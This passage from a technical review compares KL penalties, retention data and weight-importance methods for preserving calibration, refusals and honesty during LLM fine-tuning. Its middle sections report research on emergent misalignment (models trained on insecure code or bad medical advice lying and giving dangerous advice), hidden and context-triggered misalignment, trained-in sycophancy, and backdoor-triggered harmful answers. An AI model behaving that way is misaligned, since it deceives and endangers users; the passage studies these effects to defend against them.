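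The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,000 mathematics solutions, then trained it by reinforcement learning on another 43,000 problems. After the first stage, it solved 43.1% of test problems on average, compared with 39.1% after ordinary SFT. After reinforcement learning, these figures rose to 51.1% and 48.3%, respectively. With 32 attempts at each problem, the model solved 78.3% at least once, compared with 72.7%, which suggests it had kept a wider range of approaches.

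Without the KL and entropy terms, skipping the selected tokens did not always beat SFT. Qwen3-8B averaged 41.3% after the first stage, better than SFT, but Qwen3-4B averaged 39.4%, worse than the 41.0% from SFT. With both terms, Qwen3-4B reached 41.7%.

The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Where the KL penalty applies | Where it does not | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archer | The most confident 80% of tokens | The most uncertain 20% | More correct answers |
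| TokenProbe | Confident stretches, and all of any answer within the length limit | Other tokens in overlong answers | Shorter answers |
| EKSFT | Uncertain tokens and those that have drifted most | Tokens learned by imitation | More variety before reinforcement learning |

Archer and TokenProbe both keep the penalty on confident tokens, though Archer calls them knowledge and TokenProbe calls them core reasoning. Archer lets the model explore on uncertain tokens, while TokenProbe treats many of them as filler. Zeng and colleagues use the word "Wait" in one long solution to illustrate the difficulty. Early on, the model was relatively confident in the word, and it introduced a useful correction. Later, the model was much less confident in it, and one "Wait" led to about 700 tokens of rechecking a step the model had already confirmed. But they warn that useful corrections can also have low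 probability. When they cut the low-scoring parts from solutions used for training, they also removed steps that later reasoning depended on.

Archer and EKSFT treat the same tokens in opposite ways, mostly because they train on different text. Suppose four continuations of a solution are equally likely and all could work. An example answer contains only one of them, and imitating it perfectly would move the model 1.39 nats and eliminate the other three. EKSFT prevents this, so all four remain available for later reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model tries several continuations and the reward shows which ones succeed, so there is more reason to let the probabilities change.

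The choice of which tokens to restrain still matters for the behaviors in the proposal. Neither team tested calibration, but a developer who wants to preserve it should restrain the tokens that EKSFT does, because they are the ones the model is uncertain about. A developer who cares only about well-known facts could restrain the tokens that Archer does.

### The estimator changes the penalty

These comparisons assume that the same β always imposes the same kind of penalty. In practice, it depends on how the software estimates KL divergence and where the estimate enters the training. Two estimators are common. For an answer or token to which the trained model gives probability π and the reference model ρ, they are

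K1 = ln(π/ρ)

K3 = ρ/π − 1 − ln(ρ/π)

In the earlier example, where training cut the probability of helping with a harmful request from 90% to 50%, K1 is −0.59 when the model helps and 1.61 when it refuses. K3 is 0.21 when it helps and 0.81 when it refuses. Both average 0.51 nats, the correct divergence. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and varies less.

Estimators with the same average can still push the model in different directions. *A Comedy of Estimators* works out the effect of each one when a developer subtracts it from the reward or adds it to the loss:

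| Estimator and position | Average effect on the weights | Training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct for reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None, only added noise | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Incorrect | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Correct for forward KL at each token | Stable |

GRPO normally uses the K3 estimator of KL in the loss. GRPO's formula contains reverse KL, but its updates follow forward KL, so the penalty may preserve the pretrained model's uncertainty better than the formula suggests. In the earlier example, training moved 99% of the probability to one of two dates that had been equally likely. Whenever such a model gives the other date, the update gives that answer a weight of 50 (its pretrained probability of 0.5 divided by its current probability of 0.01) and raises its probability.

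Such large weights also make training noisy, and DeepSeek blames them for instability. In V3.2, DeepSeek multiplied K3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. With this correction, the updates follow reverse KL again, so the pull toward neglected answers should also weaken. A developer who applied DeepSeek's advice about domains in an ordinary GRPO program would be varying a different penalty, because ordinary GRPO uses K3 without the correction.

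*A Comedy of Estimators* compared the two stable versions by training models on competition-style mathematics. At a β of 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B did better with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, by a relative 6.21% on mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on the sciences (3.65%). The choice of estimator can therefore change results, both inside and outside the training domain, by more than many of the differences researchers attribute to β.

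The same experiments offer little support for a tight penalty on knowledge. Raising β lowered Qwen's scores on the science questions as well as on mathematics. But the science questions require reasoning as well as facts, and the scores measure only how many answers were right, not whether the model's confidence was accurate.

### Recipes without a reference penalty

*Terminal-RSI* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, has no reference penalty. The recipes for GLM-5, Kimi K2 and K3, and TMax also omit it. Lambert attributes the penalty's smaller role mainly to verifiable rewards, which are harder to exploit. The main concern in recent work is drift from the *sampling policy*, the version of the model that generated the answers used for training.

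This drift has two common causes. Large systems save time by generating new answers while training continues, so the model has often changed before it learns from them. Also, even with identical weights, the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Small differences add up over the many steps of an agent's task. According to Lambert, instability in TMax increased when the agent took more than ten turns and was absent when it took fewer than five.

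Developers usually respond by ignoring the affected data. *GLM-5* (2026) discards a token if its probability under the training software is more than twice or less than half its probability under the generating software. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discards a whole response if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. DeepSeek combines a reference penalty with a similar filter, which drops an unsuccessful answer if the model has moved too far from the version that wrote it.

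Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, trained Qwen 3.5 9B on terminal tasks without a reference penalty. Its score on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 20.5% to 29.6%. When the model had access to a terminal, its score on competition mathematics also rose, from 72.2% to 93.3%, although the training tasks came from a different field. The researchers did not test calibration, refusal or honesty.

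Their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Training became steadier with higher numerical precision in the model's final layer, more answers per problem, and repairs to the *sandboxes*, the isolated computers on which the agent works. With less noise from the sandboxes, a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps could train smoothly to 1,000.

The evidence on whether stable training requires a penalty is mixed. Archer's developers found that training collapsed without one, and they cite ProRL's argument that dropping the penalty works mainly for base models without much SFT. Yet TMax started from a released assistant and trained successfully without a penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* found that a reference penalty prevented instability when the model generating samples lagged far behind the model being trained. A developer whose infrastructure reduces that lag may not need the penalty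 for this purpose.

However, limiting drift from the sampling policy does not preserve old behavior, because the sampling policy moves along with the model. Suppose a model starts with 70% confidence in the more likely date, and each update raises that date's log-odds by only 0.01. The first update moves the model about 0.00001 nats, far too little to trigger any filter. After 500 updates, the model is 99.7% confident and has drifted 0.34 nats from the reference.

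A small divergence from the sampling policy doesn't show that training is working. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) compared several methods on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of search tasks. Two of them, ENTR and M2PO, ended with almost the same small divergence, but ENTR reached a reward of 0.337, while M2PO and the other methods reached between 0.275 and 0.30.

### References that change during training

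A fixed reference becomes less useful as the model improves, because it penalizes good changes along with bad ones. Ziegler and colleagues' early work on GPT-2 used a controller that adjusted β but kept the reference fixed. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) instead have the reference model respond to what the trained model writes.

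The trained model first answers a question. The frozen reference model then receives both, with instructions to correct only the mistakes and repeat the rest. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, the trained model learns to imitate it. Otherwise, the correction has no effect. A good answer can therefore avoid a penalty even if it is very unlike anything the reference model would have written.

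Ma and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on general conversation and programming. With an ordinary KL penalty, reward and drift both leveled off early. With no constraint, reward rose at first and then collapsed. With the refiner, reward and drift both kept rising. In a separate experiment, adding the refiner to DAPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model's average score on four Python tests by 30.8% in relative terms.

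The refiner suits abilities that ought to improve, but it wouldn't keep calibration near an old standard because it works only from the text of an answer. If the model should be 70% sure of a date but gives that date every time, each answer looks sound and the refiner has nothing to correct. It could fix an unwarranted "certainly", but only if the reward favored the correction.

A simpler approach is to replace the reference with the current model from time to time. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that such resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty. But small biases in the reward can then accumulate, as they do over repeated rounds of training.

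GLM-5's developers returned to older models only after reinforcement learning had finished. They had trained the model in stages, first on reasoning, then on agentic tasks and then on general ones, and skills from earlier stages could deteriorate in later ones. In a final stage, the model answered prompts from the earlier stages, and the checkpoint from the end of the relevant stage acted as its teacher. The usual reward gave way to

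ln( π_teacher / π )

at each token, where π is the probability from the model in training. Averaged over the model's own answers, this quantity is the reverse KL divergence from the teacher with a minus sign, so maximizing it pulls the model toward the teacher.

This stage gives each domain its own reference model, even though the earlier reinforcement learning had no reference penalty. It also avoids balancing β against a reward, because nothing in this stage rewards the model for moving away from its reference. But the teachers are post-trained checkpoints, and a model that imitates their token probabilities will learn their overconfidence along with their skills.

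## Experiments that hold chosen behaviors fixed while others are trained

GLM-5's developers restored faded skills after reinforcement learning. A developer can also try to prevent a behavior from fading by penalizing drift from a reference model only on the prompts or token positions where that behavior matters. Prompts that carry such a penalty are called *retention data*. In most experiments of this kind, the reference model is an aligned assistant and the behavior to keep is good conduct. They therefore put a strong penalty on changes in conduct, where the original proposal would use a weaker one.

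### Emergent misalignment

Much of this work responds to *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad example causes bad behavior in unrelated areas. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not have this effect.

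### Seven ways to protect conduct

Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to train a model on narrow data without changing its behavior more widely. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and wanted it to give bad advice only on medical questions. The bad advice stands in for behavior that is useful in one setting and dangerous elsewhere, such as modest power-seeking in a model that manages workers. To preserve the model's other behavior, they used about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers.

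The simplest method mixed these examples into the training data, with or without extra weight. Another trained on the medical data as usual and added a KL penalty on the retention data:

L = L_task + β · E[ KL(π ‖ ρ) ]

Here L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, E is the average over the retention prompts, and ρ is the original Qwen3-8B. A third method kept the model's internal activations on the retention examples close to their original values, and a fourth applied DPO to pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. The other three methods restricted the direction of the weight updates.

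Plain mixing left the model's general conduct slightly worse than no protection did. Giving the examples more weight improved general conduct, but the model then learned less of the medical behavior. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of the two, and the KL penalty did better still with longer training. No method avoided the trade-off. Results varied little between runs.

In the second experiment, which concerned honesty, Clarke and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always right, and asked the model to confirm it. The model got better at this and at related arithmetic, but it also became more sycophantic. It more often confirmed wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly when asked directly, including questions about capital cities and medicine. The retention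 data consisted of replies that corrected users' mistakes about capital cities.

The KL penalty again did well, as did the constraint on internal activations, but a method that changes the direction of updates did best. This ranking is uncertain because each method had six training runs and the 95% confidence intervals were wide, even for training with no protection.

Protection also depended on what the retention data was about. Corrections about capital cities did not stop the model from confirming wrong greatest common divisors; only retention examples about greatest common divisors did. Clarke and colleagues studied this further with an artificial task, in which a Gemma model learned to color points on a plane according to their position and an accompanying word. When they then changed the rule for words naming positive emotions, such as "happy", accuracy on every other category of word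 fell to zero.

Adding one food word, paired with its old colors, restored accuracy on that word but on few other foods. Adding five words from one category improved accuracy more within that category, and often in others too. Accuracy recovered easily on meaningless strings but slowly on words for negative emotions, and adding those emotion words seldom helped other categories. The behaviors hardest to protect were therefore those closest in meaning to the one that had changed. If the same holds for refusals, a developer who changes how a model refuses questions about drugs should expect its answers to harmless questions about drugs to be hard to preserve, and should include many such questions in the retention data.

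### Why the penalty beat mixing

A reader of the post was surprised that the KL penalty did so much better than mixing. If the retention answers came from the reference model, the reader argued, the penalty should act much like a larger share of retention data. The mathematics supports this. For answers y that the reference model writes, the average imitation loss is

E[ −ln π(y) ] = H(ρ) + KL(ρ ‖ π)

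where H(ρ) is the reference model's entropy, which training cannot change. Imitating the reference model's own answers therefore amounts to a forward KL penalty. Clarke and colleagues used reverse KL, but the two are nearly equal while drift is small.

They replied that the answers in their retention data came from other sources. Imitation taught the model the quirks of that dataset, and some of its preferred answers were better than the alternative without being good. Imitation also pulls the model toward somebody else's wording from the first step, whereas the KL penalty starts at zero, because the fine-tuned model and the reference are initially identical, and acts only once the model drifts.

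Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, give evidence that the source of the answers matters. They fine-tuned four assistants on five harmless tasks, such as mathematics and medical questions, and replaced 10% of the data with safety examples. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers afterward:

| Safety examples | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
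| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| BeaverTails, a public dataset | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| Aegis, a public dataset | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| The model's own answers | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

Using BeaverTails as the safety data made three of the four models much less safe than using no safety data. Using the models' own answers instead worked well in every case, but Fang and colleagues had a separate safety model find the unsafe ones, which they replaced with safe answers. A KL penalty would have preserved those unsafe answers along with the rest.

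A KL penalty also gets more information from each example, because the reference model gives a probability for every token, while an example answer shows only one acceptable token at each position. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on data that was 10% harmful, and compared imitating the answers in a set of alignment examples with applying a forward KL penalty on the same examples. With only ten examples, imitation left 31.5% of answers harmful, compared with 4.6% for the KL penalty. Imitation needed at least 100 examples to become comparably safe. Both versions also removed the parts of each update that conflicted with safety, so the comparison doesn't show how either would do alone. The imitated answers again came from an outside dataset, which may explain some of the gap. The KL version needed nearly twice as much computing, measured in memory and time, because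 it had to run a reference model.

### Where the penalty applies

The post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports a more complete success with retention data. It first fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To limit this spread, the post had GPT-4o rewrite the medical examples as closely parallel ones in other fields, such as finance, and penalized KL divergence from the original chat model on those examples. The best models trained with this penalty gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

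Mixing good advice from other fields into the training data did not work, because misalignment still spread when only a sixth of the data was bad. Misalignment disappeared when the bad advice was diluted about twelvefold, but at that dilution the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. The KL penalty probably did better here than in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues because the retention examples closely resembled the training examples in form and covered many fields.

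When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned again. They found that general misalignment fits the medical data better than narrow misalignment and needs a smaller change to the weights. A commenter suggested that it fits better because a model that misbehaves only on medical questions has to distinguish them from other questions, and a question about jaw pain might be dental. If the model misclassifies a question and gives the bad answer only 1% probability, the loss on that choice is 4.6 nats. A model that always misbehaves avoids this loss.

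A weak penalty could also hide misalignment. Some models gave no misaligned answers in the tests until the researchers scaled up the weight changes that training had produced. A developer who tunes β only until the model passes a test may therefore leave the penalty too weak.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, applied the KL penalty to the training data itself. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad examples in programming, law, medicine and security. They also tested several other defenses, some of which mixed in ordinary assistant data equal to 5% of the training set. For the KL penalty and three of these mixtures, the averages over the four fields work out as follows, in percent:

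| | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained field | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Random assistant data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| The same kind of prompts, with the model's own answers | 1.9 | 36.6 | 14.5 |
| Selected assistant data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

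A high figure in the middle column means that the model learned what it was trained on. The KL penalty cut this learning nearly in half because it applied to the same answers that had to change. The selected data consisted of answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, excluding refusals. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the KL penalty reduced general misalignment more than the selected data did, but it prevented even more of the narrow learning.

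The penalty also interfered with some legitimate tasks. One was simplifying algebra in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division had swapped meanings. On the three versions with swapped symbols, the model reached 30% to 38% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, but 0% or 1% with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions about texts in Faroese, which the models had rarely seen. Accuracy on those questions was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

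Reinforcement learning on school mathematics shows the effect of penalty strength more clearly. Without a penalty, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the penalty strength β set to 0.1, it reached 87.7%. It reached 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1.0, which is below its starting score. Adding assistant data did not reduce the gain. A penalty on all the training prompts is the uniform penalty that the proposal criticizes, and these lower scores support the criticism. Applying the penalty to separate retention prompts instead avoids much of the conflict between the penalty and learning the task.

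The two teams disagree about mixing. Kaczér and colleagues added about 270 examples, close to the roughly 300 that failed for Clarke and colleagues, so the amount of data doesn't explain the disagreement. The quality of the examples probably matters, since Clarke and colleagues also got better results from a more varied safety dataset. Clarke and colleagues also used a broader definition of misalignment, counting answers that a judge scored below 80 out of 100, while Kaczér and colleagues counted only coherent answers that scored below 30. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examined such disagreements and traced much of the difference to the length of the test prompts.

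Other evidence is similarly fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct misalignment almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in response length. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning-rate schedules, and none improved general conduct without a higher training loss.

### Good conduct that depends on the context

A model can pass a test of general conduct and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing poison. It answered ordinary questions normally. But when a prompt mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

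Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary assistant conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. Training first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations left the same weakness. They did not test a KL penalty, which might do better, but the penalty would apply only to the contexts in the retention data.

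*ContextLift* (2026) supports choosing those contexts deliberately. Mixing in general safety data lowered misalignment to between 1.9% and 5.6%, but adding one sentence that hinted at the trained field raised it to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. Using the same safety examples twice did not help, but using safety examples set in contexts from the training data did, and the model still learned its narrow task about as well. This fits the experiment with colored points, in which the behaviors nearest to the change needed the most protection.

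### Holding the first tokens of a refusal

A developer can also penalize change more heavily at selected positions in an answer, rather than on selected prompts. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) chose the first five tokens in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, because a typical refusal begins there with words such as "I cannot". When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples without this penalty, its predictions changed most at these positions. After six updates, it answered 87.9% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%.

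Their objective replaces the usual fine-tuning loss for each example with

−Σ (2/β_t) · ln σ( β_t · ln( π(y_t) / ρ(y_t) ) )

The sum runs over positions t, π(y_t) and ρ(y_t) are the probabilities that the model in training and the aligned reference give to the example's next token, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z). Its gradient is the ordinary gradient at each position multiplied by

w_t = 2 / ( 1 + (π(y_t)/ρ(y_t))^β_t )

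This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was under the reference. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has made a token ten times as probable as it was, its weight is 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 after that. Training can still change most of the answer, but it can do little to change the opening from "I cannot" to "Sure, here is".

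The results below are percentages of harmful answers, except for task scores. Before fine-tuning, both models gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma 1.1, ordinary | Gemma 1.1, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
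| Harmful answers after a secret trigger | 90.9 | 10.9 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Task score | 51.7 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Task score | 41.7 | 37.4 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

The constraint lowered scores only slightly, except for Llama 2 in mathematics. That model started at 25.5%, so the constraint removed about a quarter of its improvement.

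Later tests were less favorable. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, fine-tuned newer models on 4,500 mathematics problems and 500 harmful examples. With the first-token constraint, Qwen2.5 7B scored 56.0% on mathematics, no better than before training, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 81.7%. The constrained model still gave harmful answers to 80.0% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. Llama 3.1 8B lost no mathematical ability but gave harmful answers 78.5% of the time, compared with 87.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint helped Gemma 2 9B more, cutting the rate from 86.0% to 42.5%. Wang and colleagues used five times as many harmful examples as Qi and colleagues. They were also testing a rival to their own method, so they may not have found its best settings.

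PACT selects tokens by their identity. It compares an aligned model with its base version on harmful requests and chooses the 50 tokens whose probabilities alignment raised most, including "I", "Such" and "cannot". A KL penalty keeps the relative probabilities of these tokens near those of the reference model. With PACT, Qwen2.5 7B reached 80.9% on mathematics and gave harmful answers to 29.5% of HarmBench requests.

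Selecting the tokens accounted for only a small part of PACT's improvement. In a test on sorting news articles, an ordinary KL penalty left 73.0% of HarmBench answers harmful. Limiting the penalty to the chosen tokens lowered this to 69.0%, and giving the most important tokens more weight lowered it to 51.5%. The largest improvement, to 10.5%, came from changing the reference model's input. When a training example contains a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, even an aligned model tends to continue the answer, so its predictions are a poor standard. PACT blends in the same model's predictions when it is given the answer without the request. Fu and colleagues also improved safety training by giving the reference model a different prompt from the model being trained. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often PACT refuses harmless requests, although a penalty that favors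 refusal words could make such refusals more common.

How a model learned to refuse also affects how much protection its refusals need during later training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained models on several kinds of safe response and then on 10,000 harmless instructions. Refusals with fixed wording faded fastest, while responses that explained why a request was harmful lasted longest, especially when the safety training covered more of the response. A developer can therefore reduce the need for a tight penalty by teaching refusals that later training is less likely to erase.

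### Loose at first, tight later

These experiments reverse the proposal's advice on refusal and honesty once a model has learned them. Suppose the base model refuses a harmful request 5% of the time and safety training raises this to 99%. A tight penalty toward the base model would hinder that increase. In the next round of training, with the new checkpoint as the reference, a loose penalty could let the increase be undone. At a penalty strength of β = 0.1, a reward that favors complying over refusing by only 0.24 would reduce refusals from 99% to 90%. At β = 5, the same drop would require a reward gap of 12. Raters who slightly prefer compliant answers could easily produce a gap of 0.24 but are unlikely to produce one of 12.

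Penalty strength should therefore depend on the stage of training as well as the behavior. For refusal and honesty, the penalty for moving away from the base model should be weak while the model learns these behaviors. Afterward, the penalty for moving away from the aligned checkpoint should be strong. The case is stronger for refusal, which several teams protected in different models. For honesty, the only direct evidence is a measurement of sycophancy in one small model, with wide error bars.

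A developer also has to check that a norm has improved before holding it in place. The released models that Yang and colleagues tested yielded less to rebuttals than their base versions but agreed more with users' opinions, so a tight penalty toward the final checkpoint would preserve both the improvement and the fault. It would also preserve any tendency to refuse harmless requests or to give unsafe answers in less common languages. Corrected examples, like those Fang and colleagues used, can repair such faults, while a KL penalty alone can only keep them from getting worse.

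Calibration needs a reference other than the aligned checkpoint, because aligned checkpoints are usually overconfident. A developer could keep the model close to the checkpoint on harmful requests and users' false claims, and for short factual answers either keep it close to the base model or train it with a calibration reward. The developer would then have to keep the penalty for changes in conduct during later rounds, since the model trained on bad medical advice lost its good conduct elsewhere when the penalty ended and that training continued.

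## Protecting individual parameters

A KL penalty on retention prompts requires a frozen reference model and a supply of old prompts throughout training. *Per-parameter regularization* uses the old prompts only once, before training, when the developer measures how much each weight matters to an old ability. The training loss then penalizes changes to the weights that matter most. If facts and refusals depended on different weights, a developer could use this method to preserve one while changing the other.

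### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017. Its loss, as van de Ven (2025) sets it out in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, is

L = L_new + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

Here L_new is the loss on the new task, θ_i is a weight, θ_i,old is its value before the new training, F_i is its importance to the old data, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

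Suppose two weights have importances F_i of 100 and 1, and moving either one lowers the new task's loss by 0.1 per unit. Each weight stops where the penalty rises as fast as the loss falls, and the penalty rises at a rate of λ · F_i times the distance moved. With λ at 1, the first weight moves 0.001 and the second moves 0.1, a hundred times as far.

The importance F_i is the *Fisher information*:

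F_i = E[ ( ∂ ln π(y|x) / ∂θ_i )² ]

The derivative is the rate at which the log-probability of an answer changes as the weight changes. The average is over old prompts x and answers y that the old model would give, so it needs no answer key. If a weight shifts the log-odds between two dates, its importance is p(1 − p), where p is the model's confidence in the more likely date. This importance is 0.21 at 70% confidence and 0.01 at 99%. EWC therefore protects uncertain predictions more, which suits calibration because a given shift in log-odds changes their probabilities most.

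### The link to KL divergence

The EWC penalty approximates a KL penalty on the old prompts. KL divergence is zero when the weights are unchanged and can never be negative, so its slope at that point must be zero. The first term that matters for a small change Δ is the quadratic one:

KL(ρ ‖ π) ≈ ½ · Σ F_ij · Δ_i · Δ_j

where the sum runs over all pairs of weights and F_ij is the full Fisher information matrix. EWC keeps only the terms in which i equals j. In the two-weight example, the drift is about 0.005 nats. Letting both weights move 0.1 would roughly double the progress on the new task but cost 0.505 nats, a hundred times as much drift.

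The approximation is accurate only near the starting point. If training raises the log-odds of the 70% date by 0.1, the formula gives 0.00105 nats and the true figure is 0.00104. If training raises them by 2, which raises the date's probability to 94.5%, the formula gives 0.42 nats and the true figure is 0.30.

F_i averages over particular prompts, so the choice of prompts determines which behaviors the penalty preserves. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate Fisher matrix for each skill, using that skill's data. A developer could likewise estimate one set of importances from factual questions and another from harmful requests, and give each its own λ. This would be the weight-level equivalent of a separate β for each behavior. But if a weight matters to both behaviors, the strong penalty for facts also limits how much refusal can change.

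The same formula can protect behavior. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adapts EWC to preserve safety training during later fine-tuning, and *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) uses Fisher information to limit movement in directions important to alignment.

### Why estimates of importance differ

For a model with two billion weights, the full Fisher matrix would have four quintillion entries, which is why EWC uses only the diagonal. The diagonal leaves out interactions between weights. Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, each with an importance of 1. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 doesn't change the output, yet the diagonal formula gives 0.01 nats of drift. Raising both by 0.1 causes 0.02 nats of drift, but the formula still gives 0.01.

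Researchers also estimate the diagonal in different ways and, according to van de Ven, rarely describe which one they used. He compared five of them on small image classifiers that learned ten kinds of picture, two at a time:

| Estimate of importance | Gradients used | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every possible answer to every old example | 84.9% |
| Exact on a sample | Every possible answer to 500 examples | 84.6% |
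| Sampled | One answer per example, drawn from the model | 83.8% |
| Empirical | Only the correct answer to each example | 83.3% |
| Batched | Correct answers, added up over 128 examples before squaring | 83.4% |
| No EWC | None | 69.5% |

The batched estimate goes wrong because gradients can cancel. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, their squares add up to 2, but the square of their sum is zero. The empirical estimate depends on the model being calibrated. If a model is 99% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time, the exact method gives a weight that shifts the log-odds an importance of 0.01, while the empirical method gives it 0.29. If the model were 70% sure, both would give 0.21.

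Any of the five estimators was much better than no protection, but the best λ varied widely among them. On an easier handwritten-digit task, the batched method needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact method did. A developer therefore can't copy λ from another project without also copying the estimator. When computing power is limited, van de Ven recommends using the exact method on fewer examples.

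Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, avoid the extra computation by using the running average of squared gradients that the common optimizer Adam already keeps. This average worked about as well as the empirical Fisher diagonal in six experiments. But it reflects whatever text the model was training on, so it isn't specific to factual questions unless the developer trains on them.

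### Teaching Gemma 2 Lithuanian

In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) used EWC to try to preserve the factual knowledge of Gemma 2 2B while improving its Lithuanian. They estimated importances from MMLU with the empirical method, then trained all the weights to predict text from a tenth of a large collection of Lithuanian web pages. They started from the assistant version of Gemma, so the penalty held the weights near those of a post-trained model.

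They tried λ at zero and at five values from a hundred to a trillion, and tested each model on seven benchmarks in both languages. Without EWC, accuracy fell significantly, often below the original model's. With EWC, the model forgot less English knowledge on all seven benchmarks, and its Lithuanian scores improved on all but a reading test and TruthfulQA. The Lithuanian text contained little mathematics, and the model kept its mathematical ability only when λ was above about a million.

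The researchers measured fluency by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. As λ rose, Gemma's perplexity on English text returned toward its original level. For Lithuanian, they used a second model to measure the perplexity of Gemma's answers. This perplexity stayed low until λ reached about a billion, then rose. At a trillion, training hardly changed the model. A penalty could therefore be strong enough to preserve mathematics but weak enough for the model to learn Lithuanian.

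This supports keeping a model's knowledge close to that of its pretrained version, and EWC also helped on six benchmarks that were not used to estimate the importances. But Šliogeris and colleagues did not compare EWC with an equal penalty on every weight or with a lower learning rate, which had worked well when Padmanabhan and colleagues taught models invented news, so the importances themselves may have contributed little. The study reports accuracy but not calibration.

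### Averaging weights before and after RLHF

Another way to limit changes in the weights is to undo part of them after training. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tried this on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on conversations, then repeatedly had it write 32 answers to each prompt and trained it on the answer that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common sense improved at first and then declined.

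The researchers then mixed the weights from before and after this training:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

This simple average gave a better trade-off between reward and old abilities than nearly all the alternatives they tried, including early stopping, LoRA and equal penalties on all weights. In a separate test with PPO, it also beat KL penalties with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. On reading comprehension, replaying four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data worked better than averaging, but it did worse on common sense and translation.

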